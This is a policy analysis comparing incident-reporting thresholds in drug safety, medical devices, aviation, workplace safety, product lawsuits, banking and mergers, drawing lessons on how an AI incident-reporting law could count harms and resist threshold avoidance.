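Hazell and Shakir (2006), in *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions*, collected 37 studies from 12 countries that had searched intensively for drug reactions and then checked how many had reached the official reporting system. In the median study, 94% of reactions were unreported, and the middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%. For serious reactions, the median was somewhat lower in general practice, at 80%, but still 95% in hospitals.

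Because the range is so wide, nobody would know whether a trigger set at 500 reported cases had been reached after 2,800 reactions or after 25,000.

Even very serious and distinctive reactions go unreported. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, in which the skin dies and peels off in sheets, usually because of a drug. Only 4% of 674 cases over six years reached the national monitoring programme.

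Legally requiring doctors to report drug reactions may not increase reporting much. Swiss law requires health professionals to report serious reactions, including any that put a patient in hospital. *Increasing the reporting of adverse drug reaction‐related hospitalizations* (Weber, Bartel and colleagues, 2026) found that four Swiss hospitals had sent an average of 18 reports a year between 2018 and 2022. The researchers searched the hospitals' diagnosis codes for admissions that a drug had probably caused, and read the patients' files. They confirmed 200 cases, mostly from a six-month period, and estimated a true total of roughly 500 a year, which means the hospitals had been reporting fewer than one case in twenty. More than a quarter of the 200 were acute poisonings, such as overdoses, which many doctors may not think of as drug reactions.

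Searching records that hospitals already kept led to far more reports than the legal duty had. Screening a file took a median of one minute and reporting a confirmed case took eight, so lack of time can't fully explain the earlier underreporting. Reporting probably wasn't part of anyone's routine, and nobody could tell when a report was missing.

*Active monitoring vs. spontaneous reporting of antineoplastic drug–related adverse drug reactions* (2026), a study of cancer drugs in a Chinese hospital, supports the same conclusion. Active monitoring found 160 reactions, compared with 50 through ordinary reports, and found them 6.5 days sooner on average. The gap was widest for mild reactions (95 against 15) and much smaller for severe ones (20 against 15).

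Under-reporting does more damage because it is uneven. If doctors reported one reaction in twenty for every drug and every illness, the PRR would be unaffected, because all four numbers in the table would shrink by the same proportion. *Empirical estimation of under-reporting* (2017) compared reports to FDA with the number of reactions expected from each drug's use. For statins, which lower cholesterol, the share reported ranged from about 0.01% to 44%, depending on the reaction. FDA research has also found lower reporting from American counties with more rural residents and more people with limited English, so a danger that mainly affected those groups could take longer to detect.

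### Rofecoxib: many heart attacks and no telling case

Single reports work best for rare illnesses that are often caused by drugs. FDA's examples in 1997 included aplastic anaemia, in which the bone marrow stops making blood cells, and sudden liver failure. Single reports work badly for diffuse harm, which is spread over many people and is visible in rates but rarely provable in one case. The best-known example is rofecoxib, a painkiller that Merck sold as Vioxx from 1999 to 2004.

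Merck developed rofecoxib to relieve arthritis with less damage to the stomach than older painkillers. The VIGOR trial compared a high dose with naproxen, one of those older drugs, in 8,076 patients. According to GPnotebook's *VIGOR study*, confirmed stomach and bowel events were less than half as common with rofecoxib. But serious clotting events, such as heart attacks, occurred 1.67 times per 100 patient-years with rofecoxib, compared with 0.70 with naproxen. (One patient taking a drug for one year is one patient-year.) Mukherjee (2001) calculated a relative risk of 2.38 for these events, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.39 to 4.00.

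At those rates, a doctor with 50 such patients would see a serious clotting event about once every three years if they all took naproxen, and about once every 14 months if they all took rofecoxib. No doctor could reliably notice that difference. Each case would look like an ordinary heart attack in an older person with arthritis, and examining the patient could not show whether the drug had caused it.

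A fixed count would not have helped either. Over a million patient-years, the VIGOR rates imply about 7,000 serious clotting events with naproxen and 16,700 with rofecoxib. Both drugs would cross a 500-case threshold within weeks, so crossing it would not show which was more dangerous.

Randomised trials could detect the difference with very few cases, because researchers knew what each patient had taken. *Risk of cardiovascular events and rofecoxib* combined the trials in the order they became available. By the end of 2000, the trials included 52 heart attacks among 20,742 patients, and the risk with rofecoxib was 2.30 times that in the comparison groups (95% confidence interval 1.22 to 4.33). The study concluded that rofecoxib should have been withdrawn several years earlier than it was.

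Merck had argued that naproxen protected the heart, which would have made rofecoxib look worse than it was. The same study found that naproxen reduced risk by only about 14%, too little to explain the VIGOR result. Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004, after a trial in patients with a history of bowel polyps recorded 1.50 clotting events per 100 patient-years with rofecoxib and 0.78 with a placebo. Naproxen could not explain this difference, because the comparison was with a placebo.

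In 2005 David Graham, a drug-safety scientist at the FDA, and colleagues published a study of about 1.4 million people insured by Kaiser Permanente in California who had taken painkillers of this type, and identified 8,143 cases of heart attack or sudden cardiac death. The odds were 59% higher for people taking rofecoxib than for people taking celecoxib, a similar drug, and more than three times as high at doses above 25 milligrams a day. Graham's team estimated that rofecoxib had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States, though the total depends heavily on which trial's relative risk one applies to the whole country. Even that many extra cases were hard to see in national statistics, because Americans have roughly 800,000 heart attacks a year.

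The VIGOR data also show how much a time window can matter. *Expression of Concern*, by Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen, editors of the journal that published the trial, disclosed that the data submitted to the journal had omitted three heart attacks, all in patients taking rofecoxib. Including them raises the rofecoxib total from 17 to 20, compared with four for naproxen. The trial's academic authors replied that the three heart attacks happened after the cut-off date for counting heart events. That date was a month earlier than the one for stomach events, where rofecoxib did better.

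Under FDA's current rules for drugs still in trials, when a sponsor must report an event depends on how common it is. The sponsor must report a single case if the event is rare and typical of drug injury, such as severe liver damage. If the event is common among the patients anyway, such as heart attacks in older patients, the sponsor must report it when a comparison shows that it occurs more often in those taking the drug. A chatbot that slightly raised the rate of a common harm would call for a similar comparison. The sponsor of a trial has a comparison group, which a company selling a drug to the public usually lacks.

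### Trend reporting for medical devices

EU law on medical devices still contains a trigger based on rising frequency. Article 88 of Regulation 2017/745 requires manufacturers to report a statistically significant increase in the frequency or severity of non-serious incidents or expected side effects, if the increase could significantly affect the balance of the device's benefits and risks and has led or may lead to unacceptable risks to people's health or safety. Serious incidents must be reported individually within 15 days, and sooner for deaths. Expected side effects are exempt from individual reporting if the manufacturer has documented and quantified them and made them subject to trend reporting under Article 88.

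The device rule avoids two of the problems with FDA's doubling test. It compares incidents with the frequency the manufacturer predicted in the device's technical documents, so the baseline doesn't rise along with a slow increase in incidents. It also uses statistical significance, which accounts for the amount of data. If a manufacturer expects one minor failure in every 1,000 uses, it should see about 50 failures over 50,000 uses. Seeing 70 would be an increase of only 40%, but chance would produce a number that high less than 1% of the time. Over 2,000 uses, the manufacturer should see two failures. Four would be double the expected number, but chance would produce four or more about 14% of the time, so the increase wouldn't be significant and the manufacturer wouldn't have to report it.

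The manufacturer still predicts the normal frequency and chooses the statistical method and observation period. It has to write the method and period into its surveillance plan, which makes it harder to pick a convenient test after seeing the results. But if its initial prediction is too high, the frequency can later rise a lot without triggering an alarm. The choice of method also affects the risk of false alarms. A manufacturer that tests every month at the usual 5% level has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, even if nothing has changed. Using a stricter level reduces that chance but makes a real increase take longer to detect.

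The manufacturer still needs to know how often people use the device, and for many devices it knows only how many it has sold. National authorities may assess a trend report and require the manufacturer to act, but they depend on the manufacturer to detect the trend.

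## Aviation: one death, listed occurrences and a risk score

Aviation law, like drug law, requires a report after serious harm to one person. Such harm is much easier to recognise in aviation because it happens on a particular flight, usually in front of witnesses. Airlines must also report many events that hurt nobody. European authorities then score each reported event by how bad an accident it could have caused and how close it came to causing one.

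### The definition of an accident

Most countries base their definition of an accident on Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation, which the UN's International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) administers. ICAO's *Aircraft Accident Reporting* (2018) summarizes an accident as an event in which someone dies or is seriously injured, the aircraft suffers damage that needs repair, or the aircraft goes missing. Under the fuller wording in the UK Air Accidents Investigation Branch's *Definition of Aircraft Accident and Serious Incident* (2004), an accident involving an aircraft with people on board must also happen between the time someone boards intending to fly and the time everyone has left.

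This makes it fairly clear where one incident ends and the next begins. If the same faulty part seriously injures one passenger on each of 600 flights, there are 600 accidents, and the airline must report each of them. The duty to report arises without anyone having to decide whether to add them together.

The US version is Part 830 of the federal transport rules, published in eCFR's *Notification and Reporting of Aircraft Accidents or Incidents and Overdue Aircraft* (1988). An injury is serious if it

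- requires more than 48 hours in hospital, starting within seven days of the injury;
- breaks any bone, apart from simple fractures of fingers, toes or the nose;
- causes severe bleeding or damages a nerve, muscle or tendon;
- involves an internal organ; or
- involves second- or third-degree burns, or any burns over more than 5% of the body.

A doctor can check all of these without knowing anything about aircraft. Annex 13 adds verified exposure to infectious substances or harmful radiation. It excludes injuries from natural causes, injuries that people inflict on themselves or each other, and injuries to stowaways hiding outside the normal cabin areas. Part 830 does not state these exclusions.

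Both sets of rules count an injury as fatal only if the person dies within 30 days. SKYbrary, an aviation safety reference site, reproduces ICAO's note that this limit exists "for statistical uniformity only". The limit rarely affects whether an airline must report, because someone who dies on day 31 will almost certainly have had a serious injury, which already requires a report. In a law that counted only deaths, the same limit could determine whether the event had to be reported at all.

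The third way an event can qualify as an accident is if the aircraft suffers "substantial damage", meaning damage that weakens its structure or flying ability and would normally need major repair. Part 830 excludes damage to a single engine, the landing gear, the tyres or the wingtips. An airline can therefore face a repair bill of millions of dollars for an event that doesn't count as an accident, because the test concerns the aircraft's safety, not the repair cost.

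A threshold of one makes the "accident" category very broad. It includes both a runaway meal trolley breaking a flight attendant's ankle and a crash that kills 200 people. In both cases the operator must immediately notify the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent federal accident investigator, and file a written report within ten days.

### Reportable incidents with no injuries

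Annex 13 also has a category for near misses, the "serious incident", which involves a high probability of an accident. Examples are a near-collision that required an avoiding manoeuvre, or a flight so short of fuel that the pilot would have to declare an emergency. *Important Definitions Taken from ICAO Annex 13*, from Malta's air accident investigators (BAAI), includes the annex's note that a serious incident differs from an accident only in its result.

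Part 830 is less open to interpretation, because it lists the events that require immediate notice. They include a fire in flight, a failure of the flight controls, a pilot too ill to fly, and an airliner landing on a taxiway or the wrong runway. A near-collision counts if the crew was flying on an instrument flight plan and had to follow the automatic collision-avoidance system's instructions to avert a substantial risk of collision. For these incidents, the operator files a written report only if the NTSB asks for one.

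Some items on the list have numeric thresholds, such as a complete loss of information from more than 50% of the cockpit displays. Another is damage to property other than the aircraft, if the repair cost or the property's market value, whichever is lower, exceeds $25,000. The property threshold is separate from the other triggers, so an operator must still report a death or a fire when the damage estimate is low.

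Small drones have a much lower dollar threshold. Under eCFR's *Safety event reporting* (2016), the pilot must tell the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) within ten days if a flight seriously injures someone, makes anyone lose consciousness, or causes more than $500 of damage to property other than the drone. Damage is measured by the cost of repair, or by the property's value if it is destroyed. The rule doesn't specify whether to add together damage to separate items. If a drone causes $300 of damage to each of two cars, the flight is reportable only if the pilot adds the amounts together.

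The FAA's *sUAS Part 107 Safety Event Reporting System* (2026), a privacy assessment of the reporting website, repeats the $500 figure. US consumer prices have risen by more than a third since the rule appeared in 2016, so the threshold has fallen in real terms and now covers smaller accidents. A separate rule for drones that fly beyond the pilot's sight was still under federal review in early December, according to Ryan's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (2026).

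### Europe's list and its protection for reporters

The EU relies much more on reports of events that caused no harm. The recitals to *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014) explain that incidents and deficiencies often precede accidents, and that learning only from accidents had brought little further improvement. The regulation covers "occurrences", meaning any event that endangers an aircraft or a person, or could do so if not corrected. Reporting is mandatory if an occurrence may pose a significant risk to safety and falls into a listed category.

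The categories cover flying, maintenance, air traffic control and airports, and range from structural defects to mistakes in loading baggage. A second regulation lists the individual events and includes a shorter list for gliders, balloons and simpler aircraft.

The duty to report falls first on individuals, including pilots, maintenance engineers, air traffic controllers and the people who fuel and de-ice aircraft. They have 72 hours from learning of an occurrence to report it, normally to their employer, which then has up to 72 hours to tell the authority. If the employer analyses the occurrence and finds a safety risk, it must send the authority its preliminary results within 30 days of the original report and, in principle, its final results within three months.

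This system requires people to report their own mistakes, but according to the recitals, fear of prosecution may deter them. The regulation therefore restricts how reports can be used. Authorities and companies must not use them to assign blame. Employers must not penalise staff for what they report, and national databases must not contain names. Governments must not bring proceedings over an unintentional breach that they know about only because someone reported it.

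The protection does not cover wilful misconduct or severe disregard of an obvious risk, national criminal law can override it, and victims can still sue. Someone who deliberately fails to report an occurrence they were required to report can also lose protection if a colleague's report mentions them. A pilot who makes an honest mistake is therefore usually safer reporting it than staying silent.

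### How the risk score works

A long list produces many minor reports, and the EU sorts them with the European Risk Classification Scheme. *Easy Access Rules for Occurrence Reporting* (2022), compiled by the EU's aviation safety agency (EASA), reproduces the scheme's full text from Delegated Regulation 2020/2034. National authorities and EASA have had to classify reports under the scheme since January 2023. The score measures the risk of an accident and disregards the actual outcome.

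The analyst first picks the most likely type of accident the occurrence could have led to, such as a mid-air collision, a fire or a runway excursion (an aircraft leaving the runway). The analyst then estimates how many people could have died, based mainly on the aircraft's size and whether it was near a populated area. The result is a letter that indicates severity.

| Letter | Possible deaths | Value if the accident happened |
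|---|---|---|
| X | More than 100 | 1,000,000 |
| S | 20 to 100 | 500,000 |
| M | 2 to 19 | 100,000 |
| I | 1 | 10,000 |
| E | None, injuries only | 1,000 |

The analyst then works out how close the occurrence came to that accident. The scheme has eight weighted safety barriers in a fixed order. The analyst identifies the barrier that stopped the accident and adds its weight to the weights of any later barriers that were still in place. Earlier barriers don't count, because they had already failed.

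Suppose two airliners with 150 seats each are converging at the same altitude. The controller and both crews miss the conflict, and the collision-warning system is not working. At the last moment one pilot sees the other aircraft and turns away, and nobody is hurt.

| Barrier | Weight | Points in this case |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Design and maintenance | 5 | 0 |
| 2. Planning | 2 | 0 |
| 3. Rules and procedures | 3 | 0 |
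| 4. Awareness of the hazard | 2 | 0 |
| 5. Warning systems | 3 | 0 |
| 6. Late recovery | 1 | 1 (stopped the accident) |
| 7. Protections, including luck | 1 | 1 (assumed to remain) |
| 8. Low energy | 1 | Not applicable to collisions in the air |

The total is 2. Halving the total and rounding up gives the barrier score, which is 1 here, on a scale from 0 (the accident happened) to 9. Since more than 100 people could have died, the near-collision scores X1. Each letter and number has a numerical value, which follows a simple formula:

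value = s × 10^(6 − b)

Here b is the barrier score and s is 1 for X, 0.5 for S, 0.1 for M, 0.01 for I and 0.001 for E. The near-collision therefore has a value of 100,000.

Suppose a meal trolley rolls down the aisle and bruises a passenger's arm. The worst likely outcome was an injury, and an injury occurred, so the score is E0 and the value is 1,000. The near-collision has 100 times that value even though it hurt nobody. If the trolley had broken a flight attendant's ankle, the value would still be 1,000, but Annex 13 would class that event as an accident and the near-collision only as a serious incident. A death in an event that could have killed only one person has a value of 10,000, a tenth of the near-collision's value.

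The scheme also assigns colours to show how urgently an authority should act. Red scores are 5,000 or more, yellow scores are between 50 and 1,000, and green scores are 10 or less. The near-collision is red and the bruise is yellow. Analysts can add the scores together, so 100 bruises would equal one such near-collision. EASA's *Annual Safety Review 2025* (2025) compares types of accident by total score and by number of occurrences.

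These values depend heavily on judgement. If the warning system had worked and prompted the turn, the barriers would have added up to 5 and the score would have been X3, with a value of 1,000, the same as the bruise. Two analysts who disagreed about whether the pilot reacted to the alarm or to the sight of the other aircraft would therefore assign values that differ by a factor of 100. The scheme lets analysts assume that a barrier held or failed when they lack evidence. It also has its own thresholds, so an aircraft with room for 101 passengers counts twice as much as one with room for 100.

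The risk score is still useful for setting priorities, because errors of judgement matter less when the score doesn't determine whether anyone reports. An occurrence must be reported if it is on the list, and the authority reviews the risk classification afterwards. An airline that scores a near-collision too low has still told the authority about it, whereas a hospital that undercounts its patients can delay the report itself. EASA describes the method as still quite new, with only limited data so far.

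### How many reports arrive

By 2012, the EU's central database held around 600,000 occurrences and was growing daily (European Commission, 2012). According to the European Commission's *Evaluation of Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2021), reporting levels under the previous law differed between countries, partly because the countries required reports of different events. Individuals feared repercussions, and some governments held back data for fear that others would use it to compare safety records, including for marketing.

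The 2014 regulation addressed this with a common list and protection for reporters. Its recitals rule out using the shared data to benchmark safety performance. National authorities must publish a safety review every year, but its information on reports must be aggregated and anonymous. This probably encourages reporting, but it also prevents passengers and outside researchers from seeing which airlines file unusually few reports. US health law, by contrast, requires the government to publish the name of each hospital that has a large data breach.

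A rise in reports does not necessarily mean that flying has become more dangerous, and a fall could mean either that it has become safer or that staff have stopped reporting problems. EASA monitors the number of reports as an indicator of changes in safety culture. Report counts under a numeric harm threshold are ambiguous in the same way, but a regulator that receives only a few reports a year is less likely to notice that some are missing.

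### Why a count of one works for aviation

Airlines can report every death because there are so few. European operators flew more than 7.7 million flights in 2024, and EASA counted three fatal accidents with three deaths, or about one fatal accident per 2.6 million flights. A trigger set at more than 50 deaths would have missed all three. If a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day and one in 2.6 million ended in a death, there would be about 39 deaths a day. These figures don't compare safety, since a conversation is not equivalent to a flight, but no investigator could examine 39 new cases a day as thoroughly as an air crash.

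Flights are also easy to count, and each has a known operator, crew and list of passengers. AI developers can count conversations, and their logs may record an AI system's actions more completely than a flight recorder records a plane's. But the logs often end before the harm happens, and the developer may not know who the user was. A plane crash is hard to conceal from the airport, the controllers and the passengers' families, but if a chatbot's advice leads someone to stop taking a medicine, perhaps nobody will connect the illness with the chatbot. Near misses are easier to detect when an AI agent acts on a computer system that keeps its own records.

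The evidence usually survives an aviation accident. Part 830 requires the operator to preserve the wreckage, the flight recorders and all related records until the NTSB takes custody or releases them. Nobody may move the wreckage except to rescue people, prevent further damage to it or protect the public. An AI law could similarly require developers to keep the logs and the exact version of the model. This would probably cost them little, though keeping people's conversations raises privacy problems that keeping wreckage does not.

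Of these conditions, AI most clearly lacks an independent investigator. Annex 13 requires the country where an accident happens to open an investigation, and according to EASA, EU investigation authorities must examine accidents and serious incidents, with few exceptions. An airline therefore doesn't have to establish the cause before it reports. SB 53 creates no such investigator and leaves the developer to judge causation. A threshold of one death would be much harder to apply under that arrangement, because every report would amount to an admission of causation.

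Aviation law requires less reporting when these conditions are weaker. Small drones are cheap and numerous, and many of their pilots have no airline or safety department supporting them. The EU regulation exempts drones that need neither a certificate nor a declaration, unless they kill or seriously injure someone or the event involves a crewed aircraft. In the US, Part 830's list covers the most serious failures of any civil aircraft, but the FAA's drone rule has only the injury and $500 triggers. A pilot who mistakenly flies a drone into a playground but hits nobody does not have to report it.

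## How numeric triggers are avoided: workplace injuries, product lawsuits and cash reports

Employers in the United States must report work-related deaths to the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). OSHA at first required them to report hospitalizations only when an incident put a minimum number of workers in hospital, and it has since lowered that number twice.

| Period | Hospital admissions that trigger a report | Deadline |
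|---|---|---|
| 1971 to 1994 | 5 from one accident | 48 hours |
| 1994 to 2014 | 3 from one incident, within 30 days of it | 8 hours |
| Since 2015 | 1, within 24 hours of the incident | 24 hours |

### From five hospital admissions to one

OSHA's *Reporting of Fatality or Multiple Hospitalization Incidents* (1994) explains the first reduction. The agency wanted to investigate more incidents, of more kinds, and expected only about 200 extra reports a year, at a total cost to employers of roughly $1,500. The Pacific Maritime Association, an employers' group, called the threshold of three "a totally arbitrary number" and doubted that 200 more reports would teach OSHA much. The agency's reasons would indeed have justified a threshold of two equally well.

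The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), a government research institute, raised the more serious objection. If a machine injures one or two workers at a time, its owner never has to report, however often this happens, and OSHA cannot detect the pattern. NIOSH and a large trade union asked for a threshold of one, but OSHA kept it at three for another twenty years.

When OSHA (2014) finally adopted a threshold of one hospital admission, it argued that a single admission can reveal a hazard that threatens other workers. Many employers were already recording such injuries in their own logs, but OSHA normally sees those details only when it inspects the workplace. In 2010, OSHA and its state partners inspected about 1% of workplaces.

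Employers' groups replied that a single hospital admission may result from a doctor's caution or an existing illness. A consultancy, Mercer ORC, complained that after 40 years of investigating these reports OSHA had offered almost no evidence that they made work safer. OSHA conceded that it could not isolate the effect of its earlier rules. It had better evidence that employers could cope with the reporting. Six states, with 18% of the country's workplaces, already required reports of single admissions, and Kentucky said its rule had not increased the burden on employers.

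The new rule also covers amputations and the loss of an eye, whether or not the worker stays in hospital. NIOSH estimated that emergency departments treated about 15,000 work-related amputations in 2009, including some near-amputations, and sent 78% of the patients home. A trigger based on admissions alone would have missed most of these injuries. The Massachusetts health department told OSHA about 22 employers whose workers appeared to have had amputations in 2010. OSHA inspected 13 of them and issued citations after nine inspections. It had already known about only two of the 13 injuries.

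When OSHA lowered the number of hospitalizations that triggers a report, it also narrowed the time window. Suppose a chemical leak makes three workers ill and a hospital admits them all two days later. The 1994 rule required their employer to report this, but the current rule doesn't, because the admissions came more than 24 hours after the leak. The current rule is much better at catching sudden injuries to one person but worse at catching delayed illness in a group.

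### What the first year of single-injury reports revealed

Employers reported 10,388 severe injuries in 2015, including 7,636 hospital admissions and 2,644 amputations, according to *Year One of OSHA's Severe Injury Reporting Program* (2016) by David Michaels, who then ran OSHA. These figures exclude states that run their own safety programmes. OSHA had expected only about 200 more reports a year from lowering the threshold from five admissions to three. Most severe injuries at work evidently happen to one or two people at a time, so a threshold of three had excluded nearly all of them.

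Some of the reports revealed patterns. OSHA's Atlanta office, for example, noticed that many workers in supermarket delis and restaurants were losing fingertips to food slicers, and it sent safety advice to more than 3,000 locations in eight states. Each injury typically involved one worker at one business, so a threshold applied to each employer separately would probably have missed the hazard, even with injuries totaled over a year.

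Within six weeks at a Georgia food processing plant, one worker lost a finger, another lost a hand and a third went to the hospital with burns and cuts. Before 2015, OSHA would not have heard about any of these injuries. NIOSH had described almost exactly this case in its objection.

Reports from other parties exposed employers' attempts at concealment. After a staffing agency reported that a worker had lost a finger at a manufacturer, the manufacturer tried to hide a whole production line from the inspectors. It closed the interior doors, parked forklifts in front of them, turned off the lights and told the workers to be quiet. Another employer waited three days to report a fall through a roof while he bought the missing safety equipment and coached other workers to say they had always had it.

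A threshold of one still leaves many injuries unreported. Michaels estimated that employers had failed to report "perhaps 50% or more" of severe injuries, based partly on the number of claims made to state workers' compensation programmes. Large employers filed most of the reports, and OSHA believed many smaller ones had never heard of the rule. Other employers knew about it but thought staying silent would cost them little. OSHA raised the usual starting fine from $1,000 to as much as $7,000, and fined one employer $70,000 for wilfully failing to report.

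The review is OSHA's assessment of its own programme. It relies on case histories and doesn't measure whether injury rates fell, but it shows that OSHA used the reports. OSHA inspected after about a third of them and asked the employer to investigate and propose remedies after another 62%.

### Three lawsuits about one product model

Makers of consumer products have a different trigger, based on lawsuits. It supplements section 15(b) of the Consumer Product Safety Act, which requires a company to report when its information reasonably supports the conclusion that a product has a dangerous defect or creates an unreasonable risk of serious injury, a standard that leaves a lot to the company's judgement. Congress added the lawsuit trigger, section 37, in 1990. The Consumer Product Safety Commission, the federal regulator, describes it as a "safety net" for hazards that companies fail to report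 under section 15(b).

Section 37 of the *Consumer Product Safety Act* requires a manufacturer to report within 30 days once three lawsuits about a "particular model" have ended in a settlement or a judgment for the plaintiff within a set two-year period. The suits must concern death or "grievous bodily injury", such as an amputation or a severe burn. The manufacturer doesn't have to decide whether its product caused the harm, a judgement that SB 53 leaves to AI developers, and may deny in the report that it did. However, the report may come years after the injuries.

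The Consumer Product Safety Commission's *Reports Submitted Pursuant to Section 37 of the Consumer Product Safety Act* (1992) sets out how to count the suits. If a heater fire kills three members of a family and their relatives bring three suits, the suits count as one because they arose from one incident. If three people hurt in separate fires sue together, their single suit can meet the threshold once all three have settled or won. An injury doesn't count if the manufacturer settles the claim before anyone files suit.

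The plaintiff's lawyer can also affect the count. FindLaw's *Ending Secrecy in Defective Product Litigation* urges lawyers to state in the complaint that the product caused "death or grievous bodily injury", so that the suit will count. Under the Commission's rule, those words alone usually don't suffice, because the alleged injury itself has to be serious enough.

The manufacturer decides which products belong to the same model. According to the Consumer Product Safety Commission (2010), it may treat a product as a separate model if it could reasonably conclude that the differences are substantial and material. A new colour is not normally enough, and the model number is not decisive. Suits over the same defect in two different models are not added together. If a company put the same faulty switch in a heater and a fan and settled two suits about each, it would have nothing to report under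 section 37, despite having settled four suits over one fault. If the switch's manufacturer was also a defendant and settled at least three of the suits, it would have to report, because a component itself counts as a product.

An AI law modelled on section 37 would need a rule for updates. A developer may change a model every few weeks, and could argue that each update altered the model's function or safety instructions enough to create a new model, which would restart the count. The component rule is more promising, because it would count the combined harm toward the threshold for the company that supplies the model.

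The timing of settlements matters because the two-year periods are fixed. Each starts on 1 January of an odd-numbered year, and the current one ends on 31 December 2026. A settlement counts from the day the court enters an order ending the case against the manufacturer. A company could therefore settle two suits in December 2026 and two more in January 2027 without having to report them. A company that settles one suit a year over the same model will never reach the threshold of three. A rolling window covering the 24 months before each settlement would require the first company to report, but not the second.

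No published case appears to show a manufacturer avoiding a report by how it defined a model or when it settled lawsuits. This is only weak evidence that manufacturers don't do this, because the law forbids the Commission to disclose the information they must file under section 37, so outsiders can't check the reports against court records. Congress ordered comparisons of the number of reports under the two sections, but only for 1992 and 1993, according to the U.S. Code.

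*Consumer Product Manufacturers* (2021), a law firm's article in the National Law Review, remarked that companies with fewer than three relevant cases in 2019 and 2020 "could breathe a sigh of relief" when the count reset on 1 January 2021. The article also described section 37 as leaving almost no room for interpretation. That is true of whether a case has settled, but manufacturers still have to judge whether two products are the same model. The Commission itself notes that a manufacturer might decide that its lawsuits concern different models and so are not reportable.

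### Cash reports and the crime of structuring

US banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 to the government. A customer could otherwise avoid this by making several smaller deposits, so Treasury rules require a bank to treat cash deposits as one if it knows they were made by or for the same person in one business day. A customer who deposits $6,000 at each of two branches on a Monday has deposited $12,000 under this rule, and the bank must report it. If the customer deposits $9,500 on Monday and $9,500 on Tuesday, neither day's total exceeds $10,000.

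Congress made it a separate crime, called structuring, to arrange transactions to avoid a cash report (U.S. Code, *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited*). The penalty is up to five years in prison, or up to ten if the structuring is part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in a year. Prosecutors don't have to show that the money came from crime, according to the law firm Combs Waterkotte's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirements*.

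Prosecutors must prove why the customer split the payments, but how much they must prove has changed. Waldemar Ratzlaf, who wanted to pay a gambling debt in cash, bought cashier's cheques for less than $10,000 each at several banks. The Supreme Court held in 1994 that prosecutors had to show he knew that structuring was illegal, according to the Justice Department's *Sample Instruction*. Congress removed that requirement the same year. Since then, prosecutors have only had to prove that the defendant was trying to avoid the report, according to the Justice Department's *Structuring*.

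The ban on structuring has harmed people whose money was legal. Carole Hinders, who ran a cash-only restaurant in Iowa, kept her deposits below $10,000 because, she said, her mother had told her this saved the bank paperwork. In 2013 the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) seized almost $33,000 from her account without charging her with a crime, and it later dropped the case. In 2017 the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration found that the money had come from legal sources in 91% of the structuring cases it sampled. A 2019 law allows the IRS to seize structured money only if it came from an illegal source or the owner structured it to conceal another crime.

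These cases show how hard it is to infer a motive from a series of amounts just below a threshold. A shop that takes about $9,000 a day and deposits it every evening produces the same bank records as someone dividing up a larger sum. A bank can add the deposits together without knowing the customer's motive, and an unnecessary report harms the shop much less than a seizure would.

A law can also forbid splitting without mentioning motive. Since 2011 the U.S. Code has prohibited manufacturers from dividing production of a children's product into small quantities that "have the effect of evading" safety tests by outside laboratories. A similar ban would suit AI incident reports, since regulators would struggle to prove why a developer had divided its incidents as it did.

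### A pile-up just below a merger threshold

Merger reports provide some of the clearest evidence of bunching. Companies planning an acquisition in the United States must notify the competition authorities if its value exceeds a threshold, with some exceptions. Kepler, Naiker and Stewart (2023), in *Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition*, found about 40% more deals just below the threshold than would be expected if the threshold had no effect.

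A preference for round numbers is unlikely to explain this, because the government now adjusts the threshold every year, usually to an amount that isn't round. Another sign of avoidance is that deals just below the threshold more often had terms that gave the companies room to negotiate or assign a lower value. After these deals, profit margins and product prices rose at the buyers and their competitors, which suggests that the authorities would have wanted to examine some of the unreported mergers.

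The method can show that avoidance is common, but not who did it. If a range contains 140 deals where 100 would be expected, about 40 are there because of the threshold, though the total doesn't identify which ones. The excess is a good reason for a regulator to examine deals in that range, but not to penalise any one company.

Injury counts are harder to adjust than the price of a company, because nobody can negotiate how many people went to hospital. But a developer has similar freedom when it decides which injuries belong to one incident. Researchers can test whether mergers bunch just below the reporting threshold because press releases and commercial databases cover many deals that companies didn't have to report. To run the same test on AI incidents or health breaches, they would need published figures on the sizes of incidents and breaches below the threshold.

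### Two hundred injuries filed as five incidents

Suppose an AI model sometimes misreads the units in a prescription and recommends too high a dose. Over five months this fault injures 200 people, 40 each month. The law requires a report when a single incident injures at least 50 people. The developer counts each month's injuries as a separate incident, so none reaches the threshold and it reports none of them.

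The developer could reach the same result in other ways. Five companies might each run a medical app on the model and record 40 injuries, much as a vendor's clients keep separate counts after a health data breach. The developer might have updated the model four times and opened a new file for each version, or it might sort the injuries by type of drug. A developer might use any of these divisions for ordinary business reasons.

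Under a common-cause rule, all injuries from the same fault count as one incident. The total is then 200, four times the threshold. The developer would have to report after the 50th injury, early in the second month. How well the rule works depends on the other elements of the trigger.

| How the law counts | Highest total | Must the developer report? |
|---|---|---|
| Each month's file separately | 40 | No |
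| By common cause, with no time window | 200 | Yes, early in the second month |
| By common cause, within any 30 days | 40 | No |
| By common cause, but the developer learns of only one injury in five | 40 | No |

A common-cause rule can therefore fail if its time window is short. EU rules for financial firms apply a common-cause test to repeated incidents over six months, which would be long enough to catch this case.

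The law also has to define what counts as a single cause. If the definition is too narrow, the developer could treat wrong doses of insulin and wrong doses of painkillers as different faults, even though both come from misreading units. If it is too broad, "the model makes mistakes" would be a single cause and every injury would count towards the same total. A workable test is whether one correction would have prevented all the injuries. Engineers may not know this at first, so the developer should have to combine its files if it later discovers that the injuries in them share a cause.

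This still gives the developer a reason not to investigate. A law could weaken that reason by presuming that similar injuries from the same model have a common cause unless the developer shows otherwise, much as US health privacy law presumes a breach. The presumption would sometimes group unrelated injuries and lead to an unnecessary report, but that seems a minor problem compared with missing 200 injuries.

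A common-cause rule can also miss harm. If five unrelated faults in the model each injured 40 people, the developer would not have to report any of them under a threshold of 50, even though the model had injured 200 people in total. Counting by model, as section 37 does, would catch this case. A law could use both tests, with a higher threshold for the total across all faults.

### Splitting, ambiguity and failure to look

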